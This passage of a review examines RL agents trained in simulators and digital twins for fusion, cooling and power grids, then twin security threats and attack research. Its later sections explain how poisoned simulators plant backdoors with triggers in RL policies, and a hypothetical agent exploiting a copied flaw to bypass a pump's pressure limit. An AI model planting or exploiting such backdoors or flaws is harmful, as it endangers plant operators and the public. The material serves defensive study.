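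The simulator calculates the currents in the coils and the balance of forces on the plasma, but not how heat and current spread through the plasma. The team represented those effects with a few adjustable numbers, which they varied at random in training within ranges taken from past experiments. They also added the delays, sensor noise and power-supply errors they had measured on the machine.

When the agent entered conditions in which the team knew the simulator was unreliable, the simulated run stopped and the agent received a large penalty. This directly defends against optimisation bias, because the agent gains nothing from simulator errors in conditions it has learned to avoid. The defence works only for errors the engineers already know about.

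In each experiment, a conventional controller first formed the plasma. At a preset moment, the trained network took over all 19 coils with no further tuning. Over most of a one-second test, its errors were well within the team's goals. The shape error of 0.75 cm is an estimate, because the magnetic sensors cannot observe the plasma's edge directly. Software reconstructs the edge afterwards, typically to within about 1 cm. The same software supplied the starting conditions for training, so an error in it could affect both the network's training and its score.

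The goals were accuracy targets, and the main results do not compare the agent with a conventional controller pursuing the same targets. They show that an agent trained only in simulation can run this machine, but not that it does so better than a conventional controller would. The team's main claim is that the method takes much less design work for each new plasma shape.

On the hardware, the power supplies could stick at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the team penalised currents near zero in training, and the agent learned to cross zero with a higher voltage. Some quantities also settled slightly away from their targets. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* describes a conventional remedy for this.

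In this 2026 study, researchers trained an agent in a simulator rebuilt from past experiments, then ran it in more than ten plasma discharges. They paired the agent's network with an integral term, which adds up the remaining error over time and acts to reduce it. A standard component outside the AI therefore corrected for some of the simulator's errors.

Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's past experiments instead of from a simulator. They doubted that the records were varied enough, since different coil voltages can produce the same plasma, and there would be few or no records of a new shape.

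### Cooling systems without a simulator

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, which cool water to carry heat out of a building. They point out that a physics model takes substantial effort to build, which is hard to justify for an older building. Zhan and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that simulators of server rooms are hard to calibrate and leave such large gaps that policies trained in them are hardly deployable. That claim is too broad, at least for an agent that controls a single setting, because Meta's pilot had by then been running for about three years.

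The old controller at Luo and colleagues' sites followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly changed in the plant records. The first models trained on those records learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load, often without using the agent's actions at all. Their predictions were accurate but didn't help the agent choose an action.

The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They then chose models by this test, even when the ordinary prediction error was higher. Later they trained only on data from periods when the agent was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data. A twin calibrated to records from a plant with fixed settings could have the same fault, and its average error would not reveal it.

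The agent therefore had to experiment on the real plant, and did so in about 5% of its decisions. Several safeguards made this tolerable:

- The agent could choose only actions that satisfied 59 fixed limits.
- It discarded any action that its model expected to break one of 24 further limits, on quantities such as water temperature.
- The building's own control system could still alter an unsafe command.
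- Control returned automatically to the old rules if the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch it off, and only Trane could switch it back on.

The limits also caused problems. Facility managers had never needed to write them all down, and some combinations left the agent with no permitted action. Others ruled out sensible actions that the old controller was taking. The engineers had to find and relax these limits one by one.

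Sensors also drifted. In one case, the water in a shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C), and a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's sensor reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, but if the pipe's sensor was the faulty one, the water would have been 2°F too warm while the records showed compliance.

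Zhan and colleagues trained their agent on 15 to 20 months of records from each of two server rooms. They also fitted a model of heat flow to help the agent generalise, but its training data came from the records. Before giving it control, they inspected its proposed actions without carrying them out. The data centre's operator first let it run four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The software averaged each command with the previous four to prevent sudden changes. The team reports no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours and describes no failures of the agent in the production rooms.

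### Results that stayed in the simulator

Some papers read like deployment reports although the agent never controlled the plant. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) present a twin of a real data centre's cooling system. The twin is designed to simulate every proposed command, replace unsafe ones with the nearest safe alternative, and show the result to an engineer if needed. According to the abstract, they validated the platform on a real cooling system and saved up to 4.09% of its energy, but the comparison behind that number took place in the twin.

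The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86%, nearly half the size of the saving. The error would cancel out if it were the same under both controllers, but the best agent blew less air than the baseline, which lowered simulated fan power. It also chose colder water, which lowered pump power but raised chiller power. The saving is the net result of these effects, so it depends on the twin being accurate at settings the old controller seldom used. The team measured the error while calibrating the twin to historical data and does not describe separate validation measurements.

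Many results of this kind come from research on power grids. The French operator RTE developed Grid2Op, a simulated environment, for a series of competitions that *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes. In Grid2Op, an agent keeps a network running by rerouting power and adjusting generators. The first competition used a standard test network with 14 nodes, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report that an agent in a later competition achieved "super-human" performance, also on a simulated network.

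RTE's researchers have planned a more modest role for AI. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that supports human operators, who would still make the decisions. The Zhangjiagang prototype went further by running on live data in a control room, but its published pass rate also came from a power-flow program.

### Separating the simulator from the safeguards

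TCV is the clearest case of a simulator producing a working controller. The policy was not trained on the machine itself, and after the handover it alone controlled the coils. It is less clear which part of the training mattered most, because the successful runs combined random variation of the plasma, realistic delays and penalties for entering unreliable regions, and the team did not publish runs on the machine that omitted each of these in turn.

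In cooling, there is less reason to assume that the simulator makes an agent safe. Luo and colleagues' agent used no simulator, yet it kept within its limits about as often as the old controller did. Limits, fallbacks and close supervision were evidently enough on those sites. If an agent trained in a twin achieves the same record with the same safeguards, the record alone can't show that the twin made it safe.

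It would be useful to know how often the safeguards intervened. Suppose two agents each issue 1,000 commands and neither overheats the building. If the safeguards blocked two of the first agent's commands and 300 of the second's, the first probably learned its task and the second depended on the safeguards. Luo and colleagues list the events that returned control to the old rules but do not say how often they occurred. Meta gives no information about safeguard interventions.

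Gradual rollout hides an agent's mistakes in a similar way. While Zhan and colleagues' agent ran four of eleven units, the conventional controllers on the other seven could compensate if it cooled too little. This backup is a good reason to introduce an agent gradually, but it makes the early hours weaker evidence about the agent itself. The main results include only about 79 hours with the agent controlling every unit, counting the two rooms separately, so most of the evidence for safety comes from partial control.

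Google's cooling AI at first only made recommendations, which data-centre operators screened, and it took direct control a couple of years later, according to Engadget's *Google is using AI to run its data center cooling systems*. This let operators learn which advice was good before the system acted alone. Whether the system counts as a success for reinforcement learning is disputed. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to Google's, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system without a public primary source that establishes what kind of controller it was.

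A trial could separate these contributions by keeping the limits and supervision constant while alternating between the old controller, an agent trained on records and an agent trained in a twin. None of the four deployments made that comparison. Luo and colleagues ran the most careful field test of the four, but they could not measure the effect of individual safeguards and fixes because each would have needed its own long trial.

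### Baselines and unpublished failures

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure savings on different equipment. Meta's 20% is for fans, Luo and colleagues' 9% and 13% are for whole chiller plants, and Zhan and colleagues' figures cover only the cooling units inside the server rooms. In one comparison, Zhan and colleagues' agent cut the units' power from 24.5 to 19.9 kilowatts, a saving of less than 1% of the roughly 550 kilowatts the room's servers drew. The agent also tended to open the water valves further, which might have shifted work to the chillers and pumps elsewhere in the building, but the team found no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature after the agent took over.

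The baselines also differ in quality. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the old controller for three months at each site, discarded the first two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and load. Engineers had also tuned the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. This is the strongest evidence of energy savings among the three cooling cases. An important limit for infrastructure is that the agent saved least in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near its maximum capacity and the agent had few options.

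Zhan and colleagues compared periods with similar server loads. In early May, when the agent and the old controllers ran within days of each other, the saving was 14–18%. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, come from comparing the agent in late October and November with the old controllers in May. By then the agent was also running every unit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wider control from any effect of the season. In a further test in summer, each controller ran for 14 consecutive days, and the agent used less energy at every level of server load.

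Old controllers can also be easy to outperform. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that early work on learned cooling control reported savings against manually configured settings. An operator choosing between an AI agent and a well-designed conventional upgrade needs to see the agent compared with that upgrade. The same review finds that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves, so even a very accurate twin does not remove the need to measure savings at the plant.

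All three cooling reports come from organisations with an interest in the result. Meta described its own system, Luo and colleagues worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, and Global Data Solutions supplied co-authors and funding for Zhan and colleagues' study. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and Luo and colleagues are unusually open about their difficulties, but companies have little reason to report pilots that saved nothing.

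Selective publication can create an apparent benefit where none exists. Suppose 20 companies test agents that save nothing, and differences in weather and load give the measured savings a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If companies publish only savings above 5%, about three will publish, and their average will be 7.6%. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, with companies selecting which results to publish. Selective publication is a less plausible explanation for Luo and colleagues' results, because they come from months of controlled comparison at both of the sites they report. Meta's results are harder to judge because Meta does not publish the variation between weeks or sites.

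Operators' experience seems to have been less favourable than the published cases. Zhang, Yan and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operational decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. The surveys measure opinion rather than performance, but they include operators who never publish papers.

Zhan and colleagues' record of no safety violations in 2,000 hours is also limited evidence that violations are rare. If violations happened at random at a constant rate of one every 667 hours, or about 13 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record therefore can't rule out that rate at the usual 95% level. Such a rate may be acceptable if a violation means a server aisle slightly above 25°C, with time for an engineer to respond, but not if each violation disconnects a city.

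Cooling tolerates mistakes, and an agent that acts every five minutes gives people time to notice them. The Iberian disconnections were over in about 21 seconds. The TCV experiments show that fast dynamics alone do not rule out training in simulation. But the TCV team worked with one well-instrumented machine, knew its coils and power supplies, and could study each short experiment before running the next. If the agent lost the plasma, the experiment ended and no customer lost power. A grid operator must rely on models of equipment owned by many companies, with settings that NERC found wrong in a large share of cases. The operator also can't collapse the grid on purpose to find out which errors matter.

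## Threat analyses and incidents: how a twin copies, exposes and adds weaknesses

The wrong settings that NERC found in grid models came mostly from neglect and honest mistakes. Intruders cause errors on purpose, and a twin can help them in four ways. It may copy the plant's security weaknesses. Intruders who steal the twin can study the plant and rehearse an attack. The twin's software, sensors and cloud services may have flaws that the plant alone would not have. If the twin has a control link, intruders may also be able to send commands to the equipment.

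In *Digital Twin: A Comprehensive Survey of Security Threats*, Alcaraz and Lopez (2022) say that a twin attracts attackers because it helps run the plant and holds the owner's trade secrets. Voas and colleagues list five features of twins that create new security problems: dense instrumentation, measurements gathered in one place, a visual display of the plant, remote control, and shared standards for describing equipment. Lam and colleagues point out that familiar attacks can also do more damage than usual, because a twin depends on a continuous flow of accurate data.

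### Inherited vulnerabilities

An inherited vulnerability is a security weakness in a plant that engineers reproduce in its twin. Suppose a water company builds a realistic twin of a pumping station by copying the pump controller's program, its configuration file and the maintenance account that can change its settings. If the original program accepts commands without checking who sent them, the copy will too. The copied configuration file may also contain the station's real passwords and network addresses.

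The real controller might sit behind a firewall in a locked building, while analysts, contractors and AI developers can all log in to the twin's server. An intruder who finds the maintenance password on that server can try it at the station, and one who finds a flaw in the program can practise exploiting it on the twin without stopping a pump or alerting an operator.

An AI agent could also learn to exploit an inherited flaw. Exploits of ordinary simulator bugs fail at the real station because it doesn't have those bugs, but an exploit of an inherited flaw would work there too. For example, a pump controller might skip its pressure limit whenever two commands arrive in the same fraction of a second. If the twin runs the same program, an agent might discover that paired commands earn more reward, and those commands would also bypass the limit at the station. Comparing the twin's output with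 the station's would not reveal the flaw, because both would behave the same way.

The basic defences take little effort. Engineers can replace every password, key and address before the copied files reach the twin, and restrict access to the twin's server as strictly as access to the plant. They also need to patch both systems together. If they patch only the twin, later tests on it will miss weaknesses that remain in the plant. None of the threat analyses discussed here reports a real intrusion through a copied weakness.

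### The fidelity dilemma

Many twins leave out a controller's real program and use a formula for what the controller is supposed to do. This avoids copying the program's flaws and makes the twin less useful to a thief, but tests in the twin cannot reveal those flaws. If a twin runs the real program, both its owner and an intruder can use it to find them.

Udeshi, Raz and colleagues (2026) built a twin of the more detailed kind in *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems*. It runs an unmodified controller program inside a *sandbox*, an isolated software environment that records what the program does. They connected the sandbox to a simulated 14-node power network, where the controller adjusts one generator. Three seconds into a 60-second run, demand at the far edge of the network jumps by 20 MW.

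During the run, the sandbox records the processor's activity, the program's requests to the operating system, and its disk and network traffic. The researchers can line up these records with the simulated frequency and power. In their test, the requests followed the controller's regular cycle of reading measurements, calculating a command and waiting. Occasional spikes in processor activity did not coincide with events on the network, so the researchers attributed them to the operating system.

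This could help find a flaw that appears only in certain plant conditions, such as code that misbehaves when the frequency falls below a chosen value. But Udeshi and colleagues do not report finding one, and they did not plant a flaw to test detection. They used an open-source controller on an emulated Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. Their sandbox runs complete Linux systems, so it may not be able to run firmware written for a relay manufacturer's own hardware.

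Finding a hidden trigger could take a long time even with a perfect copy. Suppose the trigger depends on three measurements, and engineers divide each into 20 ranges. Trying all 8,000 combinations at one minute each would take about five and a half days. With six measurements, there would be 64 million combinations, which would take one machine about 122 years. Engineers can run copies in parallel or search selectively, but a few clean runs are poor evidence that no trigger exists.

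Speed also limits the use of real firmware in training. The controller in Udeshi and colleagues' twin runs in real time, so an agent that acted once a second would need 116 days for ten million steps. Running a hundred copies in parallel would reduce this to little more than a day, but every copy would have to be secured. For many projects, it would make more sense to train the agent with a simple formula for the controller and use the real firmware for testing.

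The dilemma is less severe if engineers separate a controller's flaws from its secrets:

| What the twin contains | What a test can reveal | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for the controller | Mistakes in the intended control method | A general idea of how the plant responds |
| Real firmware, with invented passwords and addresses | Flaws in the firmware as well | A place to look for flaws and practise using them |
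| Real firmware with all the plant's settings, passwords and addresses | Flaws caused by this plant's settings as well | All of the above, plus details needed to enter the plant |

The middle option is usually the best starting point. A determined attacker may be able to buy the same controller, so a copy of its firmware adds less to the danger than a record of how one particular plant uses it. Engineers seldom need the real passwords for testing, but some tests need the real protection settings because the flaw may be an error in them. For those tests, engineers can load the settings into an isolated copy and delete it afterwards.

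### Security twins that misjudge weaknesses

A *security digital twin* represents the computers around a plant and the ways an attacker could move between them. Each move has an estimated probability of success. A program simulates thousands of attacks and counts how many reach an important target, such as the control server.

These estimates often come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A base score does not account for the defences on a particular computer. Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, therefore tried to exploit flaws on test machines and used the success rate instead. They wrote four small programs, each with one type of flaw, compiled them with different levels of protection, and restored the machine to the same state before every attempt.

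| Type of flaw | No protection | Partial protection | Full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow (input overwrites a program's temporary memory) | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Format string (input can read or change memory) | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Use after free (a program uses memory it has released) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Command injection (the system runs a user's text as a command) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

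The protections in the table guard a program's memory, so they do not stop command injection, in which the program passes the attacker's text to the operating system as part of its normal operation.

Sammartino and Pasquini combine each measured success rate with the original estimate, giving the measurement more weight when its confidence interval is narrow. For a stack overflow with a CVSS score of 8.5, the initial estimate of 85% falls to about 3% after 100 failed attempts. A command injection flaw with a score of 7.2 starts at 72% and rises to about 99% after 100 successes. An operator who relied on the CVSS scores would repair the stack overflow first, even though the command injection is far more likely to succeed according to the updated estimates. In a simulated network of five machines, such corrections raised an attacker's estimated chance of reaching the target by 124%.

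The researchers also tested known flaws in two widely used programs. An attack on the Apache web server succeeded in all 30 attempts at every level of protection. An attack on sudo, a Linux program that grants administrator rights, succeeded in all 50 attempts without protection and failed in all 100 with the standard protections of Ubuntu 20.04.

The sudo result could badly mislead an operator. Qualys, the security company that discovered the flaw, announced in January 2021 that it had gained full administrator rights on Ubuntu 20.04 with sudo 1.8.31, the version that Sammartino and Pasquini tested. Their 100 attempts therefore failed because of the limits of the attack they used. They warn that a measured rate is only a lower bound on what attackers can do, but they still use it in their formula to reduce the estimated risk. An operator can safely raise a risk estimate when an attack succeeds,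 but needs some reason to believe that no better attack exists before lowering the estimate after a failure.

All these tests ran in a virtual machine on an ordinary computer, and none involved plant equipment. For operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, Sammartino and Pasquini also require a virtual copy, so that a test that goes wrong can't destabilise the real equipment. If the copy lacks a protection that the controller has, or has one that the controller lacks, the measured rate will be wrong. The finished security twin is also a tempting target because it contains a list of the attacks that worked.

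### Exposure and rehearsal

An attacker normally has to spend time inside a network to learn what equipment it contains and how the parts depend on each other. A twin may contain most of that information in one place. Voas and colleagues point out that when a system has thousands of separate sensors, their number alone makes it hard for an intruder to get a broad view of the system. An intruder who compromises the twin can see all the sensors' data at once.

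A thief could also use the software in a power grid's twin to choose targets, by running the same failure simulations that operators use to decide where to strengthen the grid. The Zhangjiagang network has about 100 transmission lines, so there are about 4,950 ways to lose two of them at once. A computer could simulate them all in about 12 minutes if each case took as long as one of Shi and colleagues' practice rounds.

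The closest recent case involves engineering data rather than a working twin. ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach* reports that a hacker offered to sell 139 gigabytes of files supposedly taken from Pickett and Associates, a Florida firm that surveys and designs power lines, for 6.5 bitcoin, or a little under $600,000. The 892 files reportedly include more than 800 laser scans of line corridors and substations belonging to Tampa Electric, Duke Energy Florida and American Electric Power. Today's General Counsel's *Cyber-Crook Claims Data Was Stolen From Major Utilities* (2026) reported in January that nobody had independently confirmed the theft.

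If the files are genuine, they show where lines, towers and vegetation are. ITPro's description suggests that they do not include relay settings, passwords or a model of how power flows, so someone would need more than these files to build a twin. The alleged source was a contractor, so the case is still a useful warning that a utility can guard its own twin carefully and lose the data behind it through a firm that helped to build it.

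There is better evidence that governments build replicas to rehearse attacks. In February 2026, The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* described a platform called Expedition Cloud. The leaked files specify copies of the "real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina, including networks used for power, energy transmission and transport.

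On this platform, a reconnaissance team maps the replica, and an attack team uses the map to plan and carry out an operation. The system records every action so that analysts can replay the exercise and compare methods. The platform has no role for defenders. The files came from an unsecured server, and independent experts told The Record they had high confidence in them. The files name neither the state customer nor any attack that followed a rehearsal. A separate report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that defenders may face attacks practised on replicas of their own networks.

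Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is an older case often cited as an example of the same thing. In January 2011 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed intelligence and military experts, that Israel had tested Stuxnet at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. Neither Israel nor the United States has officially confirmed this. If the report is right, the replicas were real machines, so the case is evidence that rehearsing an attack is useful, but it does not involve a stolen digital twin.

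The other case is the Vulkan files, documents leaked from a Russian contractor and published in 2023. Empl, Koch and colleagues (2025) write in *Digital Twins in Security Operations* that the files implicate the Russian government in developing software frameworks, including Amezit and Krystal-2B, for attacks on industrial systems. The security company Mandiant, which analysed the documents, described Krystal-2B as a training platform. The files are evidence of preparation, but they do not show that anyone used a replica to plan a particular attack.

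In all these programmes, the attackers had to build their own replica. A stolen twin would save them much of that work and would probably be more accurate, because the plant's own engineers had calibrated it.

Voas and colleagues recommend encrypting a twin and its data when they are not in use, requiring more than one proof of identity at login, and giving staff only the data they need. Encryption at rest helps less during AI training, when many machines may be running unencrypted copies for days. Operators can limit the damage from a leak by removing place names and unneeded settings from training copies, deleting those copies when training ends, and holding contractors to the same rules. But removing names will not fully disguise a grid, because its pattern of lines and power plants may be enough to identify it.

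### New weaknesses in software, sensors and cloud services

A twin needs software that the plant could run without, and this software has its own flaws. In January 2026, the industrial software company AVEVA disclosed seven flaws in Process Optimization, its product for modeling refineries and similar plants (AVEVA, 2026). The worst had the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. It allowed someone with network access but no account to run their own code on the server that holds the plant model and potentially take over that server completely.

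Other flaws could let an ordinary user tamper with the model's scripts or hide code in a project file, and that code would run with the permissions of whoever used the file next. Some connections were also unencrypted by default, so an eavesdropper might read or hijack them. A tester from the security company Veracode found all seven flaws during a test that AVEVA paid for. AVEVA fixed them in a new version, and its bulletin does not report that anyone exploited them.

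The score of 10.0 has the limitation that Sammartino and Pasquini describe. An attacker must be able to reach the server to use the flaw, so AVEVA advises customers who haven't upgraded to accept connections only from trusted computers. It also advises them to track who creates, changes and distributes project files. Tracking matters especially for AI projects, because simulation models often pass between plant engineers, contractors and developers.

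A model file can also be dangerous to open. Siemens' *Multiple File Parsing Vulnerabilities in Tecnomatix Plant Simulation* (2024) warned that a malicious file could crash the simulation program or possibly let an attacker run code. Almost a year later, Zero Day Initiative's *Siemens Tecnomatix Plant Simulation WRL File Parsing Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) described another flaw in how the program reads WRL files, a format also covered by the earlier warning. Either attack works only if a user opens a malicious file or, for the later flaw, visits a malicious page. Engineers can reduce the risk by first opening outside models on an isolated computer.

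**Sensors.** Twins often rely on many cheap, networked sensors. Voas and colleagues warn that such devices may produce untrustworthy data and have little capacity for security upgrades. If an attacker makes a water company's pressure sensors read too low, engineers may calibrate the twin to the false readings. An agent trained in that twin could then learn to raise the pressure in pipes already near their limit.

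*A Digital Twin Threat Survey* (Suárez-Román, Sanz-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025) recommends *remote attestation*, in which a device uses cryptography to prove that nobody has altered its software. Checking thousands of devices one by one is slow, so researchers have designed ways to check them in groups. Two of the strongest designs in the survey need an extra secure clock in each device, and neither is protected against attacks that flood the system with traffic.

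Attestation can't establish that a reading is true. In Luo and colleagues' cooling trial, two sensors on the same water supply disagreed by 2°F because one was miscalibrated, yet both could have passed an attestation check. So could a thermometer that someone had warmed by hand. Operators therefore also need to compare sensors with each other and with physical laws. For example, the amount of water entering a closed section of pipe should equal the amount leaving it, so a persistent difference means a leak or a false reading.

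Running a twin on cloud servers makes it dependent on their security and availability. Alcaraz and Lopez warn that attackers could overload the servers to limit the simulations they can run. This is especially serious if the twin screens an AI agent's commands. When the twin stops responding, the plant must either let commands through unchecked or ignore the agent. Ignoring the agent and returning to a conventional controller is usually safer, but only if engineers have kept that controller working and tested the switch.

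Shared standards could spread an error to many plants. Suppose a pump manufacturer publishes a standard digital description of its pump and 40 water companies build it into their twins. Anyone who changed the pressure limit in the original could affect all 40. Voas and colleagues suggest publishing a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file, so that users can check whether their copy matches. They acknowledge that an attacker might change the published hash too, so they also suggest a tamper-resistant public record or separate offline copies. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the manufacturer published. If the manufacturer entered the wrong limit, all 40 companies would copy the error and the check would not detect it.

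### The control link back to the plant

An intruder in the twin may be able to move real equipment through a control link. Voas and colleagues add that the twin can make this easier than attacking the equipment directly. For example, an engineer might enter a higher pressure for one district in a water system's twin, and the twin would work out the commands for each pump and valve. An intruder with the same access would not need to understand the individual devices. An intruder who also controlled the display could show operators a normal pressure while the real pressure rose.

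AVEVA's Process Optimization software, for example, has such a link. AVEVA advertises "closed-loop optimization without manual intervention", so the software can send new operating targets to the plant without waiting for a person. AVEVA's *Saudi Aramco* (2022) describes such a system covering the whole Yanbu refinery. AVEVA also describes closed-loop control at Cosmo Oil's Sakai refinery in Japan and calls the product "process digital twin software".

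The flaws disclosed in January 2026 affected version 2024.1 and every earlier version, so the software in use at Yanbu in 2022 would have contained at least some of the affected code. An outsider still might not have been able to control the refinery, because they would first have had to reach the model server, and the plant's own controllers might have rejected unsafe targets. AVEVA's bulletin describes a possible takeover of the server but not what could happen to the equipment.

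None of the threat analyses discussed here reports a real attack that reached a plant through its twin. Suárez-Román and colleagues describe a hypothetical intruder who uses a twin to raise a building's temperature to a dangerous level. In December 2015, however, intruders took over operators' computers at Ukrainian power companies and used the ordinary control software to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A twin with permission to operate the same breakers would have given them another way to do this.

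**Breaking or limiting the link.** The strongest defence is to have no control link from the twin to the plant. A *data diode* physically limits data to one direction, so the plant can update the twin but the twin can't send anything back. The twin then can't control the plant automatically, and a person has to transfer any decision from the twin to the plant.

Even with a data diode in place, some of what the twin produces can reach the plant, because engineers who train an agent in the twin carry the trained policy across themselves to install it on a plant computer. Tampering with the twin may affect that policy, as the attack experiments in the next section demonstrate on a small scale. Engineers should therefore treat a policy file like any other software from outside the plant. They can record which version of the twin produced it and test it in a separately maintained copy of the twin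 before installing it.

If the operator needs a control link, the plant's own controllers should enforce limits that nobody can change from the twin. For instance, if a pump controller rejects any pressure target above 6 bar, an intruder in the twin can still waste energy or reduce the supply, but can't set one of 9 bar. As in the earlier voltage example, the limits must not come from the twin's files.

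### When a test is not isolated

A test environment can also affect the real world without an intruder, through a connection that its designers overlooked or failed to restrict. Voas and colleagues note that even the most secure networks have some connection to the outside world, if only when someone brings in an update on a USB key or installs new hardware.

Even a simple, untrained agent can cause harm if its practice commands reach the real plant. This could happen if engineers copy a real controller's network address into a twin and the two networks are connected. Changing the address helps, but a later update could restore it. It is safer to run the twin on a network with no route to the plant and to verify the separation before every training run.

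## Attack experiments: tampering with the simulator or its data

*Poisoning* means tampering with a simulator or its data so that AI trained on it learns something false or harmful. Isolating a twin does not prevent this. Researchers have poisoned video games, simulated robots and a simulated water plant, and some of the effects have carried over to real robots.

### How poisoning makes a bad policy look best

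*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) examines how much of an environment an attacker must change to make an agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows the original environment completely but not the agent's learning algorithm. The attacker only has to make the chosen policy earn the highest average reward in the altered environment, because any agent that optimises well will then learn it.

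Suppose an agent decides each hour whether to run a pump at normal or high speed. Normal speed earns 10 points an hour and never causes a failure. High speed earns 11, but the pump then has a 10% chance of failing at the end of the hour, and each repair takes five hours that earn nothing. High speed averages 110 points every 15 hours, or 7.3 an hour, so the agent learns to avoid it. If someone lowers the failure rate in the twin to 1%, high speed averages 1,100 points every 105 hours, or 10.5 an hour. Without any change to the reward formula, the agent now learns to choose high speed, which still has a 10% chance of breaking the real pump each hour.

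Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker's chosen policy only has to beat the policies that differ from it in a single state, which makes such an attack easier to plan. With ten states and three actions, that means beating 20 policies rather than all 59,048 alternatives. An attacker who can change the rewards always succeeds, but the worse the chosen policy originally was compared with the alternatives, the larger the change needed.

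Changing the environment's responses is harder and sometimes impossible. For example, if high speed earned only 9 points, removing its failures would not be enough, and the attacker would also have to invent failures at normal speed. The attack also assumes complete knowledge of the environment, which is plausible for someone who stole the twin or helped build it but less plausible for a stranger.

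### Training in an untrusted simulator

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when a chosen signal (the *trigger*) is present. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors using only the simulator.

In this attack, the attacker is a developer who releases a simulator for others to use. The attacker does not know what task the agent will learn and cannot tamper with the finished policy. The attacker also cannot see or change the agent's rewards, which many projects calculate outside the simulator. The simulator's physics stay accurate, but on a small share of steps, the simulator alters what the agent observes or carries out a different action from the one the agent chose.

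The simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which lowers its score because acting at random scores badly in almost any useful task. The agent therefore learns to take the chosen action whenever the trigger appears.

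Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random behaviour is never part of the best policy, the best policy in the poisoned simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. That policy is also the best one for the original task, so training the agent more thoroughly will not remove the backdoor.

The attack experiments used three standard simulated control tasks and simulations of two robot tasks. In "Intersection", a small wheeled robot must wait for another robot to pass before it crosses. In "Waiter", a larger robot must carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger appeared on 1% of training steps, and the simulator substituted random actions on roughly another 0.2% to 2.3%. The control group learned the same tasks in a clean simulator.

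| Simulated task | Obeyed the trigger | Score without trigger, backdoored agent | Score, clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (reaching) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

Higher scores are better, and each figure is an average over five training runs. The backdoored agents scored slightly lower than the clean ones in three tasks and slightly higher in two. Most of these differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

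The team also compared its attack with two older ones that can read and change the agent's rewards. On the three standard tasks, the trigger worked at most 66% of the time with one and 8% with the other. The comparison may understate how well the older attacks work, because they were designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as video games, and the team had to adapt them. In four Atari games, where the older attacks work well, the new attack still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time with the trigger on only 0.3% of steps.

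The team then ran the Intersection and Waiter policies on real robots, with a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling as the trigger. The robots did their jobs when the foam was absent. When it was present, the Intersection robot drove into another robot, and the Waiter robot turned sharply, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The team recorded these runs but reported no success rate, and it had built the simulated and real rooms to look nearly identical. The 92% and 93% in the table come from simulation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, also demonstrates backdoors on a real wheeled robot, using printed triggers. Backdoors can therefore survive the move to hardware, but nobody knows how reliably.

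Rathbun and colleagues did not test any infrastructure system. An agent that controls voltage has no camera, so its trigger would have to be something like an unusual combination of readings. The attacker would also need a way to produce that combination at the real plant after the operator had installed the agent.

### What a passed test can miss

A backdoored agent passes every test in which the trigger is absent, and running more tests of the same kind barely helps to detect the backdoor. Shi and colleagues tested their New England agent on 5,000 scenarios. If one scenario in a million contained the trigger, a test of that size would have a 0.5% chance of including it. The chance is zero if the attacker chooses a trigger that never occurs naturally.

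In one simulated task in *UNIDOOR* (2025), an agent averaged 238 points with its backdoor inactive and −859 with it active, well below an agent acting at random. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) designs policies that behave almost perfectly until someone slightly changes how the system responds to commands, so the trigger need not be a visible object or a strange reading. To find such a backdoor, testers would have to vary the plant's behaviour as well as its readings.

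### Poisoned records

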